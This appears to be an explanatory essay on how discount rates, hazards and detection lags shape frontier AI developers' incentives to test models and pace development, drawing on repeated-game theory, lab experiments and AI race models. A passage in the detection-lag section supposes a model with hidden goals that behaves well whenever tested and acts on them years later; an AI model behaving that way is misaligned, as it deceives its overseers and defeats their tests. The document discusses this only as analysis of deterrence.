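# Effective discount rates and planning horizons of frontier AI developers

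## What it means for an AI developer to be patient

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like any company, they have to weigh what they can have now against what they might have later. Economists describe this tradeoff with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down later payoffs. A company may also mark down later payoffs because it could go bankrupt, a larger firm could buy it, or a government could take control of its technology. An effective discount rate includes these risks as well as impatience. It matters for AI safety because much of the harm a developer could suffer from its own carelessness would come later.

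Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and can either release it today or spend three more months testing it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a willingness to delay release as part of responsible development, and accepts that delay can lose a company money and perhaps its lead. In an invented example, releasing today brings in $300 million of sales that would otherwise go to a competitor. But the model has a flaw that the testing would have caught, and when the flaw comes to light eighteen months from now, the developer loses $400 million in cancelled contracts.

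Without discounting, the developer should test, because the $400 million loss from releasing exceeds the $300 million gain. But the gain comes now, and the loss comes in a year and a half. If the managers discount later payoffs by 10 percent a year, the loss is equivalent to about $344 million today, so they test. At 40 percent a year, it is equivalent to about $220 million, so they release. Their decision changes at a discount rate of about 19 percent.

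Researchers have built the same timing into laboratory games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies race over repeated rounds, choosing Safe or Unsafe in each. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more within the round whatever the rival does, so a player who looked only one round ahead would pick it every time. But each Unsafe choice adds to the company's own risk of a bad draw at the end of the race, which would wipe out everything it has won.

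### Rates, factors and horizons

The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of payoff in the next period is worth today. It lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 and one-year periods, $100 million next year is worth $90 million now, and $100 million in two years is worth $81 million.

The discount rate, r, expresses the same thing per year. In continuous time, a payoff t years away has the weight e^(−rt), so a rate of 10 percent gives a weight of 0.90 after one year and 0.61 after five. Rates are easier to compare than discount factors, because the meaning of a factor depends on the length of the period. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a yearly rate of about 22 percent if the period is a year, and about 89 percent if it is a quarter.

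The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that an event ends or changes the game, given that no such event has happened yet. "The game" is the continuing relationship in which good conduct earns something later. If 100 developers each faced a 10 percent annual hazard of going out of business, about 90 would still be operating after one year and about 82 after two.

The planning horizon is how far ahead consequences still influence a decision. When the yearly discount rate is constant, one divided by the rate is a fair measure of the horizon, so a rate of 25 percent gives four years. The influence of later consequences declines gradually. At that rate, a payoff four years away still counts for 37 percent of its full value, and one twelve years away counts for 5 percent. Multiplying the horizon by a constant yearly income also gives the value today of receiving that income forever, so at 25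 percent, $1 million a year is worth $4 million.

A hazard rate has nearly the same effect on the value of future money as a discount rate. Managers who are not impatient at all, but see a 20 percent chance each year that the company folds, value a dollar due next year at 80 cents and a dollar due the year after at 64 cents. Managers who are sure of survival but discount at a continuous rate of 20 percent value them at 82 and 67 cents. The small gap arises because a 20 percent chance once a year equals a continuous rate of 22.3 percent. In the release example, the $400 million loss shrinks to $286 million for the managers who fear collapse and to $296 million for the impatient ones, and both release. In *Infinitely Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give two equivalent interpretations of the discount factor, as impatience or as a chance that the game stops.

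*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses this equivalence. Its race ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length is nine rounds. The model analysis sets δ at 0.8 only because that is the probability that the race continues.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists usually use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study when people who would gain by cheating each other once will cooperate because they expect to meet again. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting, whatever the other does. Both defect if they play only once, but if the game has no fixed end, each can adopt grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then never again. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, works through a version in which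 mutual cooperation pays 2 a round, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3. A player who defects against grim trigger gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so anyone patient enough (here, anyone whose discount factor δ is above one half) does better by cooperating.

The folk theorem generalizes the example. In an endlessly repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

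A weakness of that early version was that it allowed threats nobody would want to carry out when the time came. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a simpler threat: after any defection, everyone permanently returns to what they would have done in a single round. The threat is credible because once everyone else is defecting, nobody gains by being the only one to stop. This threat can support any outcome that all players prefer to the one-round result.

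Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that credible threats can support the whole range of outcomes in the original theorem. Their players punish harder, but only for a set number of periods. This always works with two players, but with three or more it needs a further condition, which Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains as a way for the others to punish an offender without punishing themselves. Several companies train frontier models, so the condition is relevant to them. Friedman's threat is still the natural starting point for AI developers, since "everyone goes back to racing" is easy to understand and requires no planning.

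Patience can make cooperation possible, but it does not guarantee it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because the best reply to a rival who always defects is to defect. Rasmusen calls it "meaningless" to claim that a particular behavior arises in equilibrium in such a game, since practically any behavior can. Evidence that developers are very impatient would therefore rule out restraint based on fear of later losses, while evidence that they are very patient would show only that such restraint is possible.

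The theorem also depends on assumptions that may fail for AI companies. One is that nobody knows which round is the last. If the players do know, both defect in that round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about the date does not help if everyone knows that the game must end by some deadline. Rasmusen points out that a constant yearly chance of ending avoids this problem, because a game that has lasted ten years is as likely to continue as it was on the first day. The argument probably overstates how much real people defect. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that in experiments players often cooperate in long games with a known end, and in theory a small doubt about whether the other side is fully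 rational can be enough to produce this.

The players must also be able to see what the others did, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping a safety agreement. The players must also punish anyone who cheats. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that when punishment hurts the punisher too, both sides have a reason to call it off and start over. If a developer expects its rivals to forgive it, it has less to fear from cutting corners on safety today.

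### Customers and rivals

Patience matters to an AI developer in two relationships, and the requirements differ.

A developer's reputation is at stake with customers and the public. Rasmusen calls this a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, because the seller can gain by quietly lowering quality, while buyers would happily keep buying a good product and refuse only to protect themselves. He restates a model by Klein and Leffler in which customers cannot judge quality before they buy, learn it afterwards, and never return to a firm that has sold them something bad. A firm then maintains quality only if each sale earns enough to make future sales worth protecting. If good quality costs c per unit and bad quality costs nothing, the price must be at least (1 + r)c, where r is the discount rate. The price must therefore be at least 10 percent above the cost of quality at a discount rate of 10 percent,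 and at least double that cost at a rate of 100 percent. In this model, an impatient developer can still be trustworthy, but its customers have to pay more.

The customers do not need to be patient. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, analyse a long-run player who meets a succession of opponents, each of whom plays once. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can survive if the opponent moves first, because the opponent fears an immediate response and the long-run player wants to keep its future business. Cooperation collapses if the opponent moves second or at the same time. A customer who decides whether to buy, and then receives a good or a bad product, roughly fits the case where the opponent moves first.

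A very patient developer could still neglect a danger that no customer would ever trace back to it. Askell and colleagues expect a company with a long enough time horizon to take safety seriously for the sake of its dealings with customers and regulators. But they also think that buyers will struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, and that some of the harm will fall on people who never bought anything.

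Two rival developers may each be willing to pace themselves, meaning to advance capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up, provided the other does the same. Each is also tempted to race, meaning to develop capabilities at full speed, both to get ahead and for fear of falling behind. For mutual restraint to hold, both must be patient, and each must believe that the other is. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so companies can cooperate and still compete over products and research. They add in a footnote that if AI progress is fast enough, responsible development becomes "more like a one-shot game", in which there is no later round to protect.

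Some good conduct doesn't require patience. Rasmusen distinguishes a firm that behaves well to keep its reputation from one that would behave well even if nothing bad followed from misbehaving. People at AI companies may behave well because they don't want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues think this motive is real, but leave it out of much of their analysis to study a worst case. The effective discount rate measures only how much the fear of later losses can add to this motive.

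### The formula

Written ρ, the effective discount rate is

ρ = r − γ + Σ h(1 − s)

where r is the discount rate before any risk that the game ends, γ is the yearly rate at which the stakes of the game grow, and the sum runs over every event that could end or change the game. Each event has its own hazard rate h and its own surviving share s, the fraction of the reward for a good record that the present decision-makers still receive afterwards.

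Growth enters with a minus sign because it offsets discounting. If a good reputation becomes 5 percent more valuable each year, a developer that discounts at 12 percent values it as if its worth were constant and the discount rate were 7 percent. If γ exceeds the sum of the other terms, ρ becomes negative and an endless stream of rewards has infinite value, so a growth rate that high makes sense only for a limited number of years.

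The terms for risk come from bond pricing. Duffie (2005) shows that an investor can value a bond that may default as if it were safe by adding the hazard of default, multiplied by the fraction of value lost, to the interest rate. Only this product matters, so for a developer, a 10 percent yearly chance of a collapse that destroys everything weighs as much as a 20 percent chance of a takeover that destroys half. Duffie also shows that the hazards of separate events add up as long as no two events happen at the same instant. However, he uses hazards implied by market prices, which include a premium for bearing risk. A developer's conduct depends instead on its decision-makers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

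The invented values below add up to ρ = 0.20, a planning horizon of five years.

| Term | Invented value | Effect on ρ | What one has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate r | 0.12 | +0.12 | What return funders demand, and whose preferences prevail inside the company |
| Growth of the stakes γ | 0.05 | −0.05 | How fast the value of a good record is rising, and for how long |
| Running out of cash | h = 0.08, s = 0 | +0.08 | How long the money lasts, and whether investors would supply more |
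| Takeover by another firm | h = 0.10, s = 0.5 | +0.05 | How likely a sale is, and what the present managers would keep |

A full list of events would also include nationalization, regulation that changes the terms of competition, and AI advanced enough to settle the race. The list can differ for customers and competitors. For example, a rival's bankruptcy ends any mutual restraint with that rival but not the developer's relationships with its customers, so a developer may have a longer horizon towards its customers than towards its competitors.

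The surviving share, s, measures how much of the reward for having behaved well remains, which can be very different from how much of the company or its founders' wealth remains. If a buyer pays the founders several billion dollars but would have paid the same had they skipped the three months of testing, s is zero.

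## How patient a developer must be for restraint to pay

Whether a discount rate is low enough for restraint depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners and how much it later loses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer earns R a year while it and its rival both cooperate. It earns a larger amount, T, while it cuts corners unnoticed, and less than R, P, once others are punishing it. The examples here use invented values of R = 10, T = 16 and P = 6, in hundreds of millions of dollars.

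### The critical discount factor

Suppose the rival plays grim trigger and needs one period to notice a defection. A developer that always cooperates receives R in every period, and with discount factor δ this stream is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A developer that cuts corners receives T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R. The lowest discount factor at which restraint pays, the critical discount factor, is therefore

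δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

With the invented values, δ* is 6/10, or 0.6. At 0.6, cooperating and cutting corners are each worth 25. At 0.5, cooperating is worth 20 and cutting corners 22, while at 0.7 cooperating is worth 33 and cutting corners 30. Waiting to cut corners does not change the threshold, because the developer faces the same choice in every period.

The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If cutting corners earned 26 instead of 16, δ* would be 0.8. If punishment left the developer with nothing instead of 6, δ* would be 0.375.

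If punishment lasts only n periods instead of forever, restraint is worthwhile when the gain T − R is no larger than (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ). In the example, one period of punishment lowers the developer's payoff by at most 4, so it cannot offset a gain of 6. Two periods are enough if δ is at least 0.82, and three if it is at least 0.69. If customers soon forget a scandal, the prospect of losing them may deter only a very patient developer, or none at all.

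A cheater may also escape punishment by finding someone new to cheat. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which cooperation yields 8, defecting against a cooperator yields 14 and mutual defection yields 4, so δ* is again 0.6. But if a defector can switch partners at once, and the new partner cannot check its record, it can collect 14 in every round and has no reason to stop, however patient it is. The paper's remedy is for new partners to begin with two less profitable rounds, worth 4 and then 5, before they move up to 8. A defector that starts again then loses 7 over those two rounds, more than the 6 it gained by defecting. Frontier AI developers are few and well known, so they cannot escape a bad record this easily. Still, a large customer could use the same remedy by giving a new supplier a small contract first.

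### The detection lag

The length of a period in this calculation is the detection lag, L, the time between cutting a corner and being punished for it. At an effective discount rate of ρ a year, a payoff one lag away has the weight e^(−ρL). Restraint therefore holds if e^(−ρL) ≥ δ*, which is the same as

ρ ≤ −ln(δ*)/L.

For δ* = 0.6, the numerator is 0.511, so the highest discount rate at which restraint is still worthwhile for a developer depends only on the lag.

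| Detection lag L | Highest tolerable rate ρ | Planning horizon needed | A fault that might take this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 306% a year | 4 months | A chatbot gives users plainly wrong medical advice |
| 1 year | 51% a year | 2 years | A model has a security weakness that attackers need time to find |
| 3 years | 17% a year | 6 years | A model misbehaves only after customers have come to rely on it |
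| 10 years | 5% a year | 20 years | A model has hidden goals that no test reveals |

At a rate of 306 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth less than five cents today. Hardly any company is that impatient, so nearly every developer has reason to fear a fault that would be discovered and drive customers away within two months. If the lag is three years, restraint pays only if the developer values a dollar due in a year at 84 cents or more today. In both cases the planning horizon has to be at least about twice the lag, though a different δ* would change that ratio.

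Whether the labs are patient enough therefore depends on how long a fault takes to come to light. The hypothetical developer in the previous section, with an effective rate of 20 percent, would be careful about any fault that emerges within about two and a half years. It would neglect a fault that takes longer, even though its managers, investors and finances are the same in both cases.

Users notice many faults within weeks. If a model insults people or fails at work it did well the month before, they complain in public and can easily try a competitor's product. But the lag that matters lasts until the developer loses business, which can take longer. A company that discovers a problem after a month may not be able to leave until its one-year contract ends.

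Hidden misalignment is much harder to deter. Suppose a model has learned goals that its developer did not intend, but behaves well whenever anyone tests it. The developer could have investigated further but chose not to. Several years may pass before the model can act on those goals. By then the developer may have replaced it with a successor trained partly on its output, which makes it difficult to trace the harm to the original decision. If the harm is severe enough, the developer may also have no business left to lose.

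A developer with a discount rate of 20 percent would show restraint over visible faults but not hidden ones, so good conduct over visible faults is weak evidence of good conduct over hidden ones. Earlier detection can substitute for patience. By the same formula, halving the detection lag doubles the highest discount rate at which restraint is worthwhile, so an inspection method that exposed hidden misalignment after eighteen months instead of three years would raise that ceiling from 17 to 34 percent.

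### Uncertain detection and false alarms

Some faults never come to light. Suppose that whenever a developer cuts corners, others find out at the end of the period with probability q, and if they miss it then, they never learn of it. Cutting corners for one period earns an extra T − R. With probability q, it also costs R − P in every later period, and such a stream of losses is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Setting the gain equal to the expected loss and solving for δ gives

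δ* = (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)].

When detection is certain, δ* is 0.6, as before. It rises to 0.75 at q = 0.5 and 0.857 at q = 0.25. With one-year periods, the highest discount rate at which restraint pays is 51 percent when detection is certain, 29 percent at q = 0.5 and 15 percent at q = 0.25. At q = 0.1 it is about 6 percent, a limit few private companies could meet.

A developer that cuts corners in every period and has a one-in-four chance of exposure each year will be caught after four years on average. Yet it is slightly easier to deter than a developer that knows it will be caught after exactly four years, for which restraint pays only at discount rates up to 13 percent. The chance of being caught earlier strengthens deterrence more than the chance of being caught later weakens it, because discounting gives early losses more weight.

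Bad news can also reach a developer that did nothing wrong. A criminal may misuse a well-tested model, or a journalist may mistake an ordinary bug for negligence. If a careful developer faces such a false alarm with probability f in each period, and a careless one faces an alarm with probability q, the threshold under grim trigger becomes

δ* = (T − R)/[(1 − f)(T − R) + (q − f)(R − P)].

At q = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent raises δ* from 0.75 to 0.857. At 20 percent, δ* reaches 1, and grim trigger deters no developer, however patient. False alarms reduce the protection a developer gets from being careful, because the developer may be punished anyway. They also make a good reputation less valuable, since bad luck will probably destroy it before long.

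The others cannot simply ignore alarms they believe to be false. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why, using a model in which firms in a cartel agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, all of them return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every firm knows that a low price is due to weak demand. They carry out the price war anyway, because if low prices did not trigger one, each firm would have a reason to overproduce.

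Two AI developers that had agreed to pace themselves could end up in the same position, racing for a time after an ambiguous sign that one had sped up, although neither had broken the agreement. The comparison is limited because Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms choose only how much to produce and cannot single out a suspect for punishment. AI development is far from stable, and customers can single out one developer by leaving it while staying with its rivals.

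Identifying the culprit matters more when several developers are involved. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) proves that very patient players can sustain cooperation even if they see only noisy public signals of each other's actions. The main condition is that these signals differ statistically depending on which player deviated. If a stolen model causes harm and nobody can tell which of two companies it was stolen from, this condition fails, and punishing both companies would be a poor way to make either careful. An investigation that could identify the source would help, even if it were sometimes wrong.

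Checking more often shortens the lag but can make cooperation harder. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare a lower interest rate with two changes in timing: letting players revise their actions more often, and reporting accumulated information sooner. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate makes cooperation easier, but when the rate is already low, the two timing changes make it harder. A short period provides little evidence, so players who react to it are more often mistaken.

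Suppose incidents occur at random, on average once a year at a careful developer and twice a year at a careless one, and the payoffs are again 10, 16 and 6. If customers leave for good after any week with an incident, no degree of patience makes care worthwhile. If they leave only after two incidents in the same week, care is worthwhile for a developer whose yearly discount rate is below 1 percent. If they check once a year and leave after three or more incidents, care is worthwhile at rates up to about 8 percent, provided the developer has to fix its policy for the whole year. This is still far below the limit of 51 percent that would apply if carelessness were certain to be detected after a year.

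Reporting a fault faster helps deter carelessness when the evidence is clear. When a single incident proves little, customers may deter carelessness better by judging a developer on a year's record than by reacting to each incident.

### Rivals who are not equally patient

If the payoffs are the same for both developers, each must meet the threshold. With a lag of two years, the highest discount rate that meets it is 26 percent. A developer with a rate of 10 percent would be willing to hold back, but a rival with a rate of 40 percent will race, and the patient developer then does better by racing too.

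The developers may be able to save the arrangement by dividing its benefits unequally. Suppose their discount factors over one lag are 0.80 and 0.45, so that the second developer falls short of the 0.6 threshold. If the first gives the second 1.5 of the 10 it earns by cooperating, the second earns 11.5 and its threshold falls to 0.45. The first earns 8.5 and its threshold rises to 0.75, so both now cooperate. With these payoffs, a transfer raises one developer's threshold by as much as it lowers the other's, so an unequal split can work whenever the two discount factors average at least 0.6.

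Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among Asymmetric Firms*, analyses cartels whose members have different discount factors. In these cartels too, less patient firms need larger market shares. A firm that undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market once and earns nothing afterwards, so it keeps to that price only if its share is at least 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor. Since the shares add up to one, the average discount factor must be at least one half with two firms and three quarters with four.

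This remedy is awkward for AI safety because it would give more of the market to the developer that cares least about the future, and any developer would have a reason to exaggerate its impatience. It is also unclear how rivals could transfer customers or revenue to each other without breaking competition law.

Unequal patience also lets developers trade over time. If the 10 percent developer gives the 40 percent developer $100 million today and gets $120 million back in a year, both gain, because the repayment is worth $109 million today to the first and costs the second only $80 million. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that such trades allow total payoffs that equally patient players could not reach. But they also show that players cannot sustain every mutually beneficial trade, however patient they are, because the impatient player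 receives its benefits first and may have little left to gain when it must repay.

### Reputation with short-lived customers

Patience alone does not ensure restraint between rivals. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, derive a stronger result for one long-lived player who faces a succession of short-lived ones. If the short-lived players think there is even a small chance that the long-lived player is committed to a certain action, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient long-lived player can secure nearly the payoff it would get if they were sure of that commitment.

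The proof shows that care can surprise customers only a limited number of times. Suppose they initially see a 1 percent chance that a developer is committed to always being careful, and will buy if they think it will probably be careful this time. Whenever they expect carelessness and see care instead, the probability they assign to the developer being committed at least doubles, so after six such surprises it is above one half. From then on they buy, even if the developer is only imitating a committed one.

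The developer must be patient enough to get through those six periods. If it earns nothing during them and 10 in every later period, but could have earned 6 in every period as a careless supplier, the effort is worthwhile when 10δ⁶ ≥ 6. This requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.918, which allows a yearly discount rate of up to 34 percent if each period lasts three months, but only 8.5 percent if each lasts a year.

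Customers, including those not yet buying, also have to see the developer's care. In this model, internal testing that no outsider can check does nothing for a developer's reputation. The result therefore applies best to the visible faults that are easy to deter anyway. It does not apply to two rivals who each wonder whether the other will pace itself, because both are long-lived and each may hold back to see what the other does.

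### What people do in the laboratory

Economists can set the discount factor in an experiment by ending the game at random. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a computer continued the game with a fixed probability of one half or three quarters. When a game ended, each player got another randomly chosen partner. Each student played between 23 and 77 games. T was always 50 points, P was 25, and a player who cooperated with a defector got 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, so δ* was 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08.

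The percentages of players who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games, were:

| Probability that the game continues | R = 32 (δ* = 0.72) | R = 40 (δ* = 0.40) | R = 48 (δ* = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.75 | 26 | 61 | 85 |

Only the combination in the upper left fails the theoretical test. Cooperation there fell from 29 percent in the first ten rounds of a session to under 6 percent after 110 rounds, so students did learn to defect when restraint could not pay. But cooperation was often limited even in combinations that passed. With R at 40 and an even chance of continuing, only 19 percent cooperated, although the discount factor was well above the threshold. Across the five combinations that passed, the cooperation rate rose from 39 percent early on to 50 percent.

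One reason is that δ* assumes the other player will cooperate as long as you do. A player who doubts this also has to consider the cost of cooperating alone. If X is what a player earns by cooperating while the other defects, and the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always, then cooperation pays only if

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − X).

Economists call cooperation risk dominant when it passes this test. If pacing alone earns nothing (X = 0), the threshold for two developers with the payoffs used earlier is 0.75 instead of 0.6, and with a one-year lag the highest tolerable discount rate is 29 percent instead of 51. In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39. As participants gained experience, cooperation fell from 31 to 22 percent where it was possible in equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47 to 71 percent where it was risk dominant.

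*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, final version 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and over 157,000 choices. By the seventh game, 14 percent of players began by cooperating when the discount factor was below δ*, the minimum needed to sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and 49 percent did when it was above. When cooperation was also risk dominant, the share was 56 percent. Rates varied widely around these averages. In one treatment, the continuation probability, which acts as the discount factor, was 0.75, well above a δ* of 0.5. But players who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what mutual cooperation gained, and very few people cooperated. Cooperation rates were high only where conditions were very favorable to it.

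Players responded much more strongly to the chance of future rounds once they had experience. The survey's estimates imply that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 14 percentage points in a player's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Developers' managers have business experience and can take advice, but they can't practice building advanced AI repeatedly, so the weak response of novices may be the better guide to how they will behave.

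The students may at least have understood the difference between an uncertain end and a fixed one. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a known length. Players cooperated more when the end was random, even though both kinds of game lasted equally long on average.

The survey describes experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one eighth. Cooperation stayed about as high as it would have been without these errors, because many players became more tolerant. Some waited for two or three bad results in a row before they retaliated, and others returned to cooperation after a while. This tolerance limits the harm from false alarms, but it also delays the response to real defections. A developer that expects others to tolerate two careless releases before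 they react therefore has less to fear from its first.

Players cooperate much more when they can talk first. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a chatbot, with a continuation probability of 0.80 and payoffs that put δ* at 0.35. People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without communication, and in 84 percent when they had one conversation before each game, with the same payoffs and discount factor. The chatbot nearly always opened by cooperating, which rival companies may not do, but earlier experiments between humans also found large gains from talking first.

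The participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish defection only about half the time. If AI developers were equally reluctant to retaliate, deterrence would weaken as much as if they missed half of all violations. With the payoffs used earlier, δ* would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

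## What models of AI races say about patience

Unlike the rounds of a repeated game, which all offer the same payoffs, each stage of AI development builds on the one before. A company that races for six months ends up with a better model, and it keeps that advantage after its rivals find out and start racing too, so their punishment hurts it less than a repeated game would suggest. The danger of disaster, however, gives the company some reason for restraint even if no rival ever punishes it, because if its haste led to a catastrophe that destroyed the industry, it would lose its own profits too.

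Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a game with both features in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written after several AI executives publicly called for pacing. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

### A race above a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has already built. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that the firms cannot change. A firm is pacing when its capability is level with the threshold and it develops at speed g.

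There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster occurs at hazard rate h and ends both firms' profits forever. The hazard rate may be the same at any distance above the threshold or grow with the distance. Pausing does not remove the hazard until safety catches up, because existing models remain dangerous.

Until a disaster strikes, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βA′), where α > β > 0. The firm's own progress raises its profits by more than equal progress by its rival lowers them.

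In an invented example, racing raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year (α), a racing rival lowers them by 10 percent (β), and safety advances at half the speed of racing (g = 0.5). If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, their profits grow by 5 percent without risk. With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year above the threshold, expected profits from racing grow by only 1 percent, so both firms would do better to pace.

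In general, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

which is 5 percent a year in the example. Below this lower cutoff, the firms cannot pace forever in any equilibrium. A firm that starts level with its rival and races faces the same danger as in a joint race, and it earns at least as much, whatever the rival does. It would therefore abandon any agreement that was worth less to it than racing.

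The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race no matter what. In the example, if the leader races too, its expected profits grow by 20 − 10 − 9 = 1 percent a year. If it paces, they don't grow at all until the rival catches up, so it races. It would gain by slowing down for a while only if

h > (1 − g)α,

or 10 percent a year. A firm that is merely level with its rival could not reduce the danger this way, because the rival would cross the threshold without it.

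| Disaster hazard | In the example | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Race |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | 5% to 10% a year | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pace |

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above the upper cutoff, the leader would rather slow down, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

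Firms can still race at times in the pacing equilibrium. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses and lets its rival catch up. If safety is too far behind, both race forever. Grim trigger can also sustain pacing when the firms start level on the threshold. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, it does so if and only if pacing is at least as profitable as racing.

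Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a constant hazard of 9 percent. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard instead starts at zero and grows with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### What the discount rate changes

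Neither cutoff contains the discount rate. The previous section's condition for restraint, e^(−ρL) ≥ δ*, helps to explain why. In the basic version of this game, each firm sees what the other does and can respond at once, so the detection lag L is zero and e^(−ρL) equals 1 however impatient the firms are. Restraint then depends only on whether pacing forever is better than racing forever. With a constant hazard, both streams of profit start at the same level, but one grows by 5 percent a year and the other by 1 percent, so firms prefer the faster-growing stream whatever their discount rate.

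Patience does matter if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. Racing then brings faster growth at little risk at first, and an impatient firm gives little weight to the serious danger that comes later. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the growing hazard. The firms' options depend on how the effective hazard compares with the two cutoffs. A higher discount rate lowers the effective hazard, which makes racing easier to sustain and pacing harder.

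Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by 3.2 percentage points for each year that the firms race. This case, with a discount rate of 30 percent, is one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, converted to years. The other figures below are new calculations from their formulas.

| Discount rate r | Effective hazard of the growing risk | What the firms can do in equilibrium | Longest wait for safety if the hazard is a constant 9% |
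|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 11.2% a year | Pace | 2.0 years |
| 30% a year | 9.0% a year | Race or pace | 1.2 years |
| 40% a year | 7.4% a year | Race or pace | 0.9 years |
| 70% a year | 4.7% a year | Race | 0.5 years |

The last column shows that impatience can do harm even when the hazard is constant. It covers firms that are level with each other but already above the threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, losing growth and remaining in danger in the meantime, or give up on safety and race forever. At a discount rate of 20 percent, they will wait up to two years for safety to catch up. At 40 percent, they will wait less than a year. If capabilities have already outrun safety, how long firms will wait may matter more than whether they would have been willing to pace from the start.

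At a discount rate of 70 percent, racing is unavoidable in a stronger sense. The equilibria in the table depend only on the firms' current positions, but firms could also make promises and threats based on everything that has happened before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this does not help two firms that start level on the threshold if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

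In the example, the right-hand side is 50 percent a year. The firms in the last row easily exceed it, so they race forever in every equilibrium. More patient firms facing an equally low effective hazard still could not sustain permanent pacing, but the theorem does not rule out other arrangements.

One such arrangement shows that more patience does not always reduce danger. With a constant hazard between the cutoffs, firms for which r + h is less than α can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each firm waits because it expects to get its own turn. In the example, this requires a discount rate below 11 percent. Firms this patient may choose to take turns rather than pace, which is safer but less profitable.

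Here too, the discount rate must exceed the growth rate, α − β, which is 10 percent a year in the example. But if racing doubled both firms' profits every year, the discount rate would have to be above 69 percent. The model therefore fits a maturing industry better than a booming one, unless the boom is very short.

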